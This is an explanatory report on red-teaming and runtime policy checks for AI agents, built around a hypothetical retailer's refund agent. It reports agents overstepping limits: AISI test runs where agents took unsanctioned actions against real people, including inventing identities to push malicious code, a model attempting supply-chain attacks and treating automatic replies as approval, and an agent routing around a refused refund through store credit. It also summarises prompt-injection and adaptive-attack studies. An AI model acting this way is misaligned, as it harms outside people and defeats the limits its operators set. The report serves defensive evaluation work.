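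The 2026 successor, which Dziemian and colleagues describe, tested only indirect prompt injection. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those from 2025 but not directly comparable, because most scenarios also required the agent to conceal the attack in its reply to the user. The more robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried out the harmful action, concealed or not, in 1% to 3% of attempts. That figure is more relevant to a retailer, which loses the same money on a fraudulent refund either way.

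Successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks. But the weaknesses were spread unevenly, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The formula for repeated tries therefore overstates the risk in a typical scenario and understates it in the weakest, where a real attacker would concentrate.

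Participants could read the whole conversation and knew which tool call to target, information that outsiders usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn of the conversation. That is reasonable given how much the participants knew, but a more skilled attacker might still succeed more often.

An attack that beats a strong model is more likely to work on other models than one that beats a weak model. The attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of those collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker target, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks in full, all of which worked on a Qwen model but on no closed model. If a retailer relied on this public collection to test an agent built on a closed model, the agent would pass, but the result wouldn't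 show that it could resist stronger attacks.

The models in that study date from 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes further Gray Swan rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, as well as a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on production agent software. The contest is more relevant to a retailer, whose customers use the finished agent rather than the bare model.

### Attackers who adapt

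The 3/*n* bound applies to new attacks from the same source as the ones tested. If the retailer's testers write 300 hostile gift messages and all of them fail, the bound covers other messages those testers would have written. A fraudster has no reason to write similar messages and can learn from every refusal.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with methods suited to each. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used software that repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people looked for attacks by hand. For most of the defences, the success rate rose above 90%.

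Three of the 12 defences change the prompt, and two of these are mainly meant to stop prompt injection. One marks the trusted text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, but the automated search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both on the same benchmark. Human participants found another 265 successful attacks on the first defence and 178 on the second.

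A valid statistical bound calculated from the fixed attacks would not have covered attacks found by the search, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't have changed that. AgentDojo's developers had described their attacks as relatively simple and expected others to add stronger ones. *StepGuard* still used the benchmark in August 2026, alongside the newer AgentDyn. A good score on AgentDojo's fixed attacks is only weak evidence for a defence, although a poor score is good evidence against it.

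Nasr and colleagues measured their high rates for an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. But a fraudster who sends the retailer's agent thousands of probing messages may lose the account before finding an attack that works. The study also used different benchmarks for different defences, so readers can't use its results to rank the 12 defences.

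Expert testers can also find attacks that depend on the software around the model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a US government team's test of ChatGPT Agent, which browses websites for its user. The team found two conventional security flaws and at first thought nobody could exploit them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Testing the model and the software separately would probably have missed the combined attack.

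The retailer should therefore give its testers the system prompt, the tool list and the results of each attempt, and let them revise their attacks. It should also record how hard they tried. "Three experienced testers with full information found nothing in 40 hours" is a modest claim, but it gives a better idea of the agent's strength than "0 of 300" does.

### Harmful actions without an attacker

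An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is attacking it. Testers can measure this *propensity* by giving the agent a legitimate task and counting how often it breaks the rules to finish it.

AISI discovered such behaviour by accident. In July 2026 it was testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with live internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

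AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of a low true rate. If the 44 runs were spread evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are consistent with a true rate of nearly 30%. The runs also weren't fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left behind.

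The test conditions contributed to the behaviour. Some prompts contained mistakes that made the task appear impossible within its limits, although AISI says agents also exceeded those limits in runs where the task was solvable. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't explain how agents could use the internet. AISI cannot yet be certain whether the agents believed their actions were real.

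AISI then based a test on the incident. For *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at a security exercise had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They ran each scenario five times and used other language models to simulate every tool, so no action reached a real system. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project, the most serious stage, in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios.

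These rates don't apply to ordinary use. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and switched off OpenAI's filters, which would probably have blocked much of it. They also think the model may sometimes have acted this way because it noticed that the environment was simulated. But some runs reached the 200-turn limit before the agent finished, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

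Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the instructions, telling GPT-6 Astra that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. On the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble in early testing, the number of runs with unsanctioned attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Clear instructions therefore help, but 8% is still far too high for an action that must never happen.

GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs on those ten scenarios. It always received the same automatic reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval. A retailer whose agent asks supervisors to approve refunds should test how the agent responds to empty and automatic replies.

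OpenAI's own tests put the two newer models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Both sets of results can be right, since a model may stay within limits in one kind of task and exceed them in another. OpenAI later expanded the discussion of limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), stating that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

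For the retailer, the closest equivalent is a task that the agent can't finish within the rules. A customer might have a sympathetic case but a 95-day-old order, or the refund tool might keep returning an error. The testers can see whether the agent explains the problem or looks for another way to pay the customer.

Past incidents are a good source of such cases, but they cover only failures people have already seen. AISI calls finding new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question" (quoted in Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

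### When a result goes out of date

A test result applies to one version of the model, with particular instructions, tools and data. Changing any of these can make it obsolete.

A new model may be able to do things that its predecessor couldn't. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but GPT-6 Astra solved the test in every run it completed, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models' safeguards were off and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, models went from no successes to success in every completed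 run in only one generation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

The same thing can happen with a clean result on the retailer's agent if the old model was not capable enough to carry out an attack. A model that never split a refund in the spring may be replaced by one that does. New versions can also be safer. When Dziemian and colleagues ran the same attacks on two generations of Google's model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The retailer can't assume that a new model will be safer or less safe, so it has to test again.

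A new tool lets old attacks do new kinds of damage. An injected instruction to email the supplier prices is harmless until the agent can send email. Adding a tenth tool to an agent also creates nine new pairs of tools that might be dangerous together, and the new tool's results are another place where hostile text can enter. New data can let in hostile text too. If the retailer lets the agent read product reviews, anyone who can post a review can plant text for the agent to read, and tests that planted text only in gift messages won't cover this.

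Small edits to the instructions can also change the results. Adding one sentence reduced GPT-6 Astra's violations from 26 runs to 4, so deleting a similar sentence while tidying a prompt could increase them. The retailer should store the model version, settings, prompt, tool list and data sources with every result, and rerun the tests when any of them changes. It should also add new attacks each time, because attackers improve even when the agent stays the same.

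Assumptions about the test environment can also go out of date. When it tested earlier models, AISI judged open internet access an acceptable risk. It acknowledges that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as the models became more capable.

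## How much unauthorised action runtime checks stop

Testing before release shows which harmful calls an agent might propose. Researchers measure how many of those calls a runtime check stops by running the same agent on the same tasks with the check on and off, and counting the unauthorised actions each time. They also count how many legitimate tasks the agent finishes.

Such comparisons exist for AgentCap, ActGov and the checks that Hong and colleagues coded by hand. PCAS, the system with Datalog-based rules from February 2026, is now called FORGE, and its latest results are in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026). Progent (Shi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system included for reference, restricts which tools an agent may call and with which arguments. Its figures below come from a rerun by ActGov's developers, who had a rival system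 to promote.

| Check | Agent and test | Attack | Rules | Unauthorised outcomes, off → on | Honest tasks finished, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao) | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | Hidden instructions | Hand-written for each domain | 45.6% → 5.1% | 81.4% → 78.4% |
| AgentCap | GPT-5.4, AgentDojo | Hidden instructions | The same | 33.2% → 0% | Down 7.2 points |
| FORGE (Palumbo and colleagues) | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | Hidden instructions | Source of actions and arguments | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
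| FORGE | Three models, airline service | None planted | The airline's policy | Not stated | 74.7% → 81.5% |
| ActGov (Zhang and colleagues) | DeepSeek-v4-pro, AgentDojo | Hidden instructions | Drafted by a model, reviewed by people | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% |
| ActGov | DeepSeek-v4-pro, AgentDyn | Hidden instructions | Drafted by a model, reviewed by people | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| Progent, rerun | DeepSeek-v4-pro, AgentDojo | Hidden instructions | Limits on tools and arguments | 6.1% → 0.8% | 87.8% → 81.6% |
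| Progent, rerun | DeepSeek-v4-pro, AgentDyn | Hidden instructions | Limits on tools and arguments | 8.6% → 1.4% | 76.7% → 21.7% |
| Hand-coded checks (Hong and colleagues) | GPT-5, airline service | Some customers ask for breaches | 42 requirements | 20% → 0% | 68% → 70% |
| Hand-coded checks | GPT-5, in-car assistant | None | 17 requirements | 21% → 0% | 59% → 72% |
| Hand-coded checks | GPT-5, medical records | None | 23 of 88 written rules | 23% → 0% | 59% → 67% |
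| Hand-coded checks | GPT-5, medical records | Users try to manipulate the agent | 23 of 88 written rules | 62% → 0% | Not measured |
| Open Agent Passport (Uchibeke) | Banking agent, public contest | People try to persuade the agent | Permissive, then strictest | 74.6% → 0% | Not measured |

### Attacks hidden in data

AgentCap had the largest effect on attacks hidden in data. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and on 949 attacked runs. With GPT-4o, attack success fell by almost nine tenths and the agent finished three fewer ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded and the agent finished seven fewer. On InjecAgent, another benchmark of hidden instructions, attack success fell from 23.2% to 8.6% with GPT-4o and from 12% to zero with GPT-5.4. Completion of 51 clean tasks there fell by 11.7 percentage points with GPT-4o and 5.9 with GPT-5.4.

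Each of these figures comes from a single run, so a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze the policies before the runs and included no rules against particular attack texts, but they could see the benchmark's user tasks when they wrote the policies. They knew which legitimate tasks the rules had to permit, whereas a retailer doesn't know in advance everything its customers will ask for.

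Attacks on the undefended GPT-4o agent succeeded 45.6% of the time in this study but only 25.2% of the time in Palumbo and colleagues' study, although both used AgentDojo and 949 attacked runs. The injected text or the settings presumably differed. AgentCap's 5.1% and FORGE's 0.9% therefore don't show that FORGE is the stronger system. Comparing results only within one study is safer.

In the FORGE study, each further reduction in successful attacks left more honest tasks unfinished. All the agents compared here had a simple built-in defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With that defence alone, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent finished 83.7% of honest tasks. Adding a filter, in which a model uses the user's request to pick the permitted tools, lowered these figures to 3.1% and 73.4%. Replacing the filter with FORGE's provenance rules, which check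 whether the user asked for an action and where its target came from, lowered them to 0.9% and 62.5%. A stricter set of rules, which refuses consequential calls once the agent's context contains untrusted content, lowered them to 0.6% and 33.2%.

AgentDojo's scoring slightly understates how many attacks FORGE stopped, because it counts some attacks as successful when the agent only attempts the attacker's call. If blocked attempts don't count as successes, the provenance rules let through 0.2% of attacks and the stricter rules 0.3%, so the stricter rules reduced task completion by 29 percentage points with no visible gain in safety.

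ActGov stopped nearly every attack with all four models that Zhang and colleagues tested, but only 3.1% to 11.1% of attacks had succeeded without a defence. On AgentDyn, adding ActGov did not lower the completion rate for legitimate tasks with Qwen3.6-flash, but lowered it by about three percentage points with MiniMax-M2.5 and GPT-4o mini, and by about 17 with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Zhang and colleagues built the rules on half of each benchmark's attack cases and tested them on the other half. Because they divided pairs of tasks and attacks, the same user task could appear in both halves with different attacks, which would make the test easier than one with entirely new tasks.

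Progent's results depend on the model and the benchmark. With DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDojo, it finished more honest tasks than ActGov but let through slightly more attacks. With GPT-4o mini, it finished 38.8%, against 65.3% for the undefended agent. On AgentDyn, it finished between 3% and 22% with the four models. AgentCap's developers also reran Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, where it finished 68.0% of clean tasks. They explain that a model writes Progent's rules at run time and often restricts arguments to values it can predict from the task, so a legitimate call with an unexpected value fails.

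These benchmarks use attacks prepared in advance. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published defences against attackers who adapted, most of the defences failed. A rule that checks where an account number came from should hold up better than a prompt, because rewording the hidden message doesn't change the source. But an attacker who studied the rules could look for a tool-call argument they don't protect. Zero successes in 949 runs puts the true success rate below about 0.3%, but only for attacks like those in the benchmark.

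### Agents that break the rules unprompted

Hong and colleagues mostly studied agents that were not under attack. They gave each agent the full policy in its prompt and counted how often it broke a rule that software could have enforced. In the airline test, GPT-4o broke such a rule in 52% of runs and GPT-5 in 20%, so the better model more than halved the rate without any runtime check.

The counts are somewhat uncertain. Some checks need information that the original tools didn't take as input, such as which customer owns a ticket. When a proposed call lacked this information, the researchers paused the run, rolled it back and asked the model again with the extra field. They counted the run as unsafe if the model couldn't fill in the field, so some of these runs may have lacked information but done no harm. They couldn't reproduce the call in another 10% of GPT-5's airline runs, which they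 labelled unknown.

Palumbo and colleagues report a starker comparison, but with very few trials. A GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained a fake compliance audit message with instructions to send secret merger plans to an outside address, which it described as mandatory. With only a written instruction against leaks, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Under each of three FORGE configurations, it never sent them and always completed the legitimate version of the task. For a model on its own, five clean trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%. One of the three configurations provides stronger evidence than the trial count because it has a rule that refuses every external email drawing on both untrusted and sensitive data.

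In a third FORGE test, five cooperating agents looked for links between drugs and health problems. They were supposed to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US government database of drug labels. In 15 trials without enforcement, they made 40 unauthorised queries. With FORGE they made none, because each blocked agent asked for approval and tried again. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions.

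Uchibeke cites an earlier headline result for the same system, then called PCAS, in which compliance rose from 48% to 93% across frontier models, with no violations under enforcement. If compliance meant only the absence of violations, the second figure should have been 100%, so the measure may also have required the agent to finish its task. The October 2026 revision doesn't repeat the result in its main results and reports task success for customer service instead, which makes the earlier increase hard to interpret.

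### The Open Agent Passport contest

The passport's developer, APort Technologies, runs a public contest called Vault, in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. By March 2026 the contest had recorded 1,151 sessions and 4,437 authorisation decisions, 2,419 of them refusals. Its five tiers use the same software but different policies. Uchibeke, who founded the company, compares the easiest tier with the hardest.

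The easiest tier allows transfers to any merchant, with high limits. Contestants succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts, or 74.6%. In 202 attempts the policy engine made no decision, mostly because the model declined to propose a transfer. In the other 586, the engine allowed 581 transfers and refused five. Seven of the successes date from before the engine was fully connected. The 74.6% measures how often contestants could persuade the model, since the engine allowed almost every transfer the model proposed.

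In the hardest tier, none of the 879 attempts succeeded, and a 5,000-dollar prize went unclaimed. The policy for this tier granted the agent no capabilities and set its transfer limit at zero dollars. The passport's algorithm refuses any call whose capability isn't listed, so it would have blocked every transfer, including legitimate ones. Disconnecting the transfer tool would have had the same effect. The contest had no account holders who needed to pay bills, so it didn't measure how much legitimate work the agent could complete.

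The 879 attempts do provide some evidence about the software that applies the rules. The engine made 1,911 decisions in this tier and refused every call, including 150 that were malformed, some of them probably on purpose. The model was evidently still proposing calls, and nobody found a way around the check. But Uchibeke acknowledges that contestants mostly tried persuasion and seldom attacked the software itself, where a bypass would most likely be.

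Contestants also chose their own tier, so the two groups may have differed in skill and persistence. Different contestants might have raised or lowered the 74.6%, but they would hardly have affected the zero, because no amount of persuasion could change the policy.

The attempts in Uchibeke's two tiers add up to 1,667, more than the total number of sessions, so one session must be able to contain several attempts. Uchibeke also states that the strictest policy granted no capabilities, but the list of limitations describes it as permitting transfers to approved recipients within set limits.

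The three middle tiers would be more informative, because their policies presumably permit some transfers and forbid others. Judging by the totals, the engine refused about 500 of the 1,940 decisions in those tiers. Uchibeke gives no success rates for them but plans a second paper with a full analysis. The most useful experiment would add honest customers to one of these tiers and count how many thefts and how many honest payments went through.

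### What a count of zero leaves out

A rule engine refuses every call that breaks one of its rules. If researchers then use the same rules to count violations, they must find zero, as long as the software works. Hong and colleagues call their own zeros a result "by construction", and they counted violations only in the runs without enforcement.

By other measures, the same experiments still had apparent violations. The in-car assistant's benchmark has its own score for following the policy, based partly on a language model's judgement, which rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the hand-coded checks in place. The judge still found a breach in roughly three tasks out of a hundred, although some of these may be the judge's mistakes. In the medical test, the wider Cedar rules of Mondl and colleagues would have blocked 42 of 49 adversarial runs that Hong and colleagues' rules had passed as clean.

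Hong and colleagues didn't code 11 of the 34 medical requirements they judged enforceable. The benchmark already enforced one, and the other ten needed medical knowledge the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. A run in which an agent ordered a drug in the wrong unit could therefore appear in the table as safe.

Attack success on AgentDojo is a better test in this respect, because the benchmark's developers defined the attacker's goals without reference to AgentCap's or FORGE's rules. Attacks can therefore succeed even when these systems enforce their rules correctly, so a low success rate is stronger evidence that the rules work. Most benchmarks, however, give defenders little to base rules on. Of the 80 agent benchmarks for safety or security that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 state no requirements that defenders could turn into rules and expect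 the agent to follow common sense.

Even an independent score usually leaves out harm done within the permitted limits. If the retailer permits refunds of up to 500 dollars, a 480-dollar refund to a dishonest customer for an undamaged kettle breaks no rule. Uchibeke says the passport doesn't prevent authorised actions with unintended side effects, or a series of small transfers that together exceed a limit. The tests of AgentCap and ActGov also treat the user's own request as trustworthy, so their figures cover a fraudster who plants a gift message but not one who lies in a chat.

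Checks on tool calls also don't stop wrong or harmful text. The attacks that still took effect under FORGE all concerned the agent's final reply, which FORGE didn't inspect in that test. Some of the attacks that got past AgentCap had the same kind of goal. Hong and colleagues left out requirements about tone and about not inventing facts, because ordinary software can't enforce them.

Finally, runtime checks can miss actions that aren't tool calls. FORGE covers the agent framework's tool calls and the common software libraries for web requests, but not a program that opens its own network connection. ActGov assumes that nothing can affect the outside world without passing the check. That is reasonable in an experiment where the researchers control every tool, but a company has to ensure it is true of its own systems.

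### Whether the rules work by stopping work

In many of these results, strict rules may have prevented harm only because they also kept the agent from doing its work. Several of the experiments support this explanation. For example, when Zhang and colleagues moved ActGov's rules from one benchmark to the other, no attack succeeded, but the agent finished few legitimate tasks.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues had three models write ActGov's rules specifically for AgentDyn, without human review. All three sets of rules kept attack success at or below 0.7%, but honest completion ranged from 28.3% to 53.3%, compared with 76.7% for the undefended agent. A buyer who looked only at attack success would miss the differences in honest completion.

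In the customer service tests, by contrast, agents finished more tasks with the rules than without them. In the airline test, FORGE raised the average success rate of three models by 6.8 points. Nearly all of that gain came from the 33 of 150 combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked at least one call. Palumbo and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both attribute the improvement to the agent learning why its call failed and correcting it, whereas without the check it would have made the mistake and moved on.

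Some of these gains are uncertain, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did slightly worse with FORGE in the airline test, falling from 82.5% to 81.0%. Hong and colleagues' airline gains could be due to chance for either model. Their medical agent did clearly better than a version with the same tools and no checks, but not clearly better than one that wrote its own web requests, which completed 64% of tasks. The checks also required extra information for six of the eight medical tools, and supplying it may have made the agent more careful. The safest conclusion is that these rules did no visible harm to completion and sometimes improved it.

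The two sets of results differ because the rules check different things. An airline's rule against refunding a flown ticket blocks calls that would have been wrong anyway, and a task in which a customer demands such a refund presumably counts as a success only if the agent doesn't pay. Blocking the call therefore need not reduce task success unless the rule is badly written. A rule about where a tool call's argument came from only approximates what the company cares about, so it can also block legitimate tasks, such as paying an attached invoice. The objection is therefore strong against broad rules on untrusted data but weak against a refund limit.

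For the broad rules, whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks come. Let *a* be the share of tasks that someone attacks, *Δs* the drop in attack success and *Δu* the drop in honest completion. Ignoring any change in how many attacked tasks the agent finishes, the check pays for itself if

*loss per successful attack ÷ loss per failed task > (1 − a)Δu ÷ (aΔs)*

Suppose one task in a thousand is attacked, and a failed task costs the retailer six dollars of staff time. With the AgentCap results for GPT-4o, the check saves money overall if a successful attack costs more than about 460 dollars. With the ActGov results for DeepSeek-v4-pro on AgentDyn, a successful attack would have to cost more than about 12,700 dollars, far more than a refund but perhaps less than a leaked customer database. The attack rate won't stay fixed, because a fraudster who finds a message that works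 will send it again. If one task in a hundred were attacked, the 12,700-dollar threshold would fall to about 1,260 dollars.

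## Using test findings and runtime checks together

An attempt to misuse the agent does harm through a tool call only if the model proposes a harmful call and the rules then permit it. The chance of harm per attempt is therefore a product:

*P(harm) = P(model proposes a harmful call) × P(rules permit that call)*

Testers can estimate the first factor by attacking the agent with the check switched off. The second factor is the share of harmful calls that the rules permit. The rules permit a much larger share of all calls, because most are legitimate, so using that figure would give the wrong answer.

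Suppose the retailer's testers make 1,000 attempts to get money they aren't owed. The model proposes a harmful refund in 200 of them, and the rules permit 10 of those 200. The chance of harm per attempt is 20% × 5%, or 1%.

In the easiest tier of Uchibeke's Vault contest, the first factor was about 74% and the second about 99%. In the hardest tier, the second factor was zero, so the first factor made no difference.

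### Attackers who know the rules

The 5% in the retailer's test depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose. Suppose their 1,000 attempts break down like this:

| What the tester asked for | Attempts | Harmful calls proposed | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund over 500 dollars, or on a stranger's order | 950 | 190 | 0 |
| A refund under 500 dollars on the tester's own recent order, with a false claim of damage | 50 | 10 | 10 |
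| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 10 |

The model gave in to 20% of the requests of each kind. The rules stopped every request of the first kind and none of the second, so the 5% only reflects the testers' choice to make 50 of their 1,000 attempts with the second kind. A fraudster who knows the rules will use the second kind every time. The second factor is then 100%, and the chance of harm is 20% per attempt, or 89% over ten independent attempts. The first factor may rise too, since a 60-dollar refund on a broken kettle looks like ordinary work.

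A fraudster can easily learn the rules. The 90-day limit is probably on the retailer's website, and a fraudster who sees whether each request is paid or refused can find an unknown limit between 0 and 1,000 dollars, to the nearest dollar, in about ten tries by halving the range each time. Vault's contestants couldn't read the policy they faced. That hardly mattered in the hardest tier, where the policy allowed nothing, but it would matter for any policy that permits some transfers.

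Rules that look for suspicious wording are weaker still. *AgentRedBench* (2026), a test of agents connected to workplace software such as Gmail and Salesforce, describes rule engines as valuable when a company can list its policies in full, but notes that attackers rephrase their text to avoid rules that match known phrases. A rule on the refund amount doesn't have that weakness, because rewording the text can't make a refund of 6,000 count as 500.

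The refund rules still limit the size of each loss. If the fraudster succeeds 20% of the time and takes $480 each time, the average loss is $96 per attempt. Without the rules, the same success rate on refunds of $6,000 would bring the average loss to $1,200 per attempt. The retailer should estimate the chance that someone who has read the rules will cause harm, and separately calculate the most that the rules would let that person take.

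### Which method finds a failure and which stops it

The formula leaves out harm that never passes through the check, such as a false promise the agent makes in chat. The table includes this kind of harm along with the refund agent's other possible failures.

| Failure | Example | What finds it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden tool | The agent tries to change a price | A review of the tool list and rules | Default deny, or not connecting the tool |
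| Excessive amount | A 6,000-dollar refund | A solver, or test requests around the limit | A rule on the amount |
| Harmful call within limits | A 480-dollar refund for an undamaged kettle | Adversarial testing, and later fraud reports | Sometimes the model's judgement or a human reviewer; a lower limit reduces the loss |
| Harmful sequence | Four refunds on one sofa | Tests that add up the outcome of a whole run | A running total or session label, once somebody has written the rule |
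| Misleading text | A promise of 6,000 dollars in chat | Tests that read the agent's replies | Model training, a filter on replies, or staff |
| Route around the enforcement point | A shell command that contacts the payment service | Security testing of the software and network | A blocked network path, with the credential held only by the gateway |

A rule stops the first two failures reliably, and the retailer can check this almost entirely without the model. Attacking the agent in tests is still useful, because it shows how often the rule will be needed. Rules do much less against a false claim of damage or a false promise, so there the retailer depends on how the model behaves.

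Combining the two methods matters most for sequences of tool calls. A rule limiting the running total of refunds is short, but the retailer may not think to write it until a tester splits a refund across several calls. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and identified limits on combined actions and runtime enforcement as the two main remaining gaps in agent authorisation.

Testers also have to check both what an agent says and what it does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool call, which a test of its text alone would miss. Testing only actions would miss the agent that promises a customer 6,000 dollars and pays nothing.

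### From a test finding to a rule

The retailer can turn a test finding into a rule and the recorded attack into a *regression test*, which it reruns after every change to check that the old fault hasn't come back. Before enforcing the new rule, the retailer does a dry run on live traffic. It then uses refusals in the log to find ideas for further tests, and repeats the cycle when it adopts a new model or tool.

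In the split-refund example, suppose testers pose as a customer who wants 1,900 dollars back on a sofa and doesn't want to wait for a supervisor. They hold 40 chats with the 500-dollar limit switched on, and in nine of them the model pays the full amount in four refunds. The first factor is therefore 22.5%. The second is 100% because every refund is under the limit.

The retailer starts with the log. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* counts a record's failure to explain a finding as a second finding. If the log stores the amount and decision for each refund but not the order number, the four refunds look unrelated, and the retailer has to fix the log as well as the rules.

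The same source recommends sorting the response into immediate mitigations, structural changes and accepted risks. As an immediate mitigation, the retailer might send any second refund on the same order to a supervisor. The structural change is to keep a running total of refunds on each order and cap it at 500 dollars. The accepted risk might be that a customer's total refunds across several orders have no limit.

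Before using the new rule, the retailer uses a solver to check whether it permits any request the old one refused. The solver finds a request for 600 dollars on an order with a previous total of minus 100 dollars. The payment records should never contain such a total, but the rule doesn't exclude it. Requiring the total to be at least zero prevents this.

### Turning the attack into a regression test

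The retailer can build two tests from the recorded attack. One sends the four refund requests straight to the decision point and checks that it allows the first and refuses the rest. The test has to recalculate the total paid after each decision, because the new rule blocks the second refund. When the third request arrives, the total is therefore still 480 dollars, instead of the 960 dollars in the original recording. This test needs no model and gives the same result every time, so the retailer can run it whenever anybody edits a rule.

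The other test repeats the conversation with the live agent and checks how much money has been paid out by the end. It also shows what the model does after a refusal. One clean run is weak evidence, because if the model still split refunds 22.5% of the time, the retailer would need 12 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

For each attack, the test suite should include a few similar but legitimate requests. A customer who returns two 40-dollar cushions from one order should get both refunds, and a supervisor should still be able to approve a full refund for the sofa. Without such cases, a rule that refused any second refund on an order would pass the tests.

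*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes this as two stages. In exploration, people or software search for new failures, and in consolidation, the company turns a selection of them into reproducible tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every new deployment pass the whole suite before release. Passing a growing suite can give false confidence because it shows only that previously found attacks fail, so exploration has to continue alongside it.

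*CART* (2026) describes one way to divide a testing budget between known weaknesses and areas that have had little testing. One program creates an attack, the target responds, and a judge evaluates the evidence during the test run. The framework then allocates the budget using Thompson sampling, which favours the options most likely to succeed given the results so far but still tries uncertain ones.

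### The dry run

AWS offers a log-only mode for its gateway and recommends reviewing the logged decisions on live traffic before switching to enforcement. Suppose the retailer tests its new limit on total refunds per order this way for two weeks and logs 37 refunds that the rule would have blocked. Staff review each one and find that 31 were legitimate. In a typical case, a supervisor had approved a 700-dollar refund for an oven, and the next day the agent refunded the 15-dollar delivery charge. Refunds on the order already exceeded 500 dollars, so the rule would have sent even this small refund back to the supervisor.

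The retailer changes the total to count only refunds that nobody approved. That removes the 31 false alarms but opens a small gap, because a customer could now get the full price of the oven with approval and another 500 dollars without it. The retailer closes the gap by adding a rule that total refunds on an order can't exceed what the customer paid. The testers then attack both rules again and add the oven case to the regression suite.

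A dry run is a good way to find honest requests that the runtime check would refuse, because most requests come from honest customers. It provides little evidence about attacks, which may be rare or absent in any two-week period. The known vulnerability also remains open during the dry run, so the retailer needs to temporarily refer second refunds to a supervisor.

AWS describes log-only mode as a setting for the policy engine attached to a gateway. If the retailer switched its existing engine to log-only to try out one rule, the old 500-dollar limit would presumably stop being enforced too. It would be safer to test new rules on a copy of the traffic while the old ones stay in force.

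A model judge may give different verdicts on the same call, as Pogorelec reports of Google's judge, so the retailer should submit each call to it several times during the dry run.

### What the refusals show

AWS recommends setting alarms for sudden increases in refusals once the rule is in force. An increase may mean that someone is attacking the agent, that a rule is wrong, or that a new model writes its calls differently. Someone has to read the refused calls to find out which.

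Suppose the retailer's log shows that after a second refund is refused, the agent often calls `issue_store_credit` within a minute. The retailer connected this tool last month with its own limit of 200 dollars. The model has found another way to satisfy an insistent customer, and the running total doesn't include store credit. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency, warns that agents can "unpredictably seek, probe, and execute multiple paths to achieve their goals".

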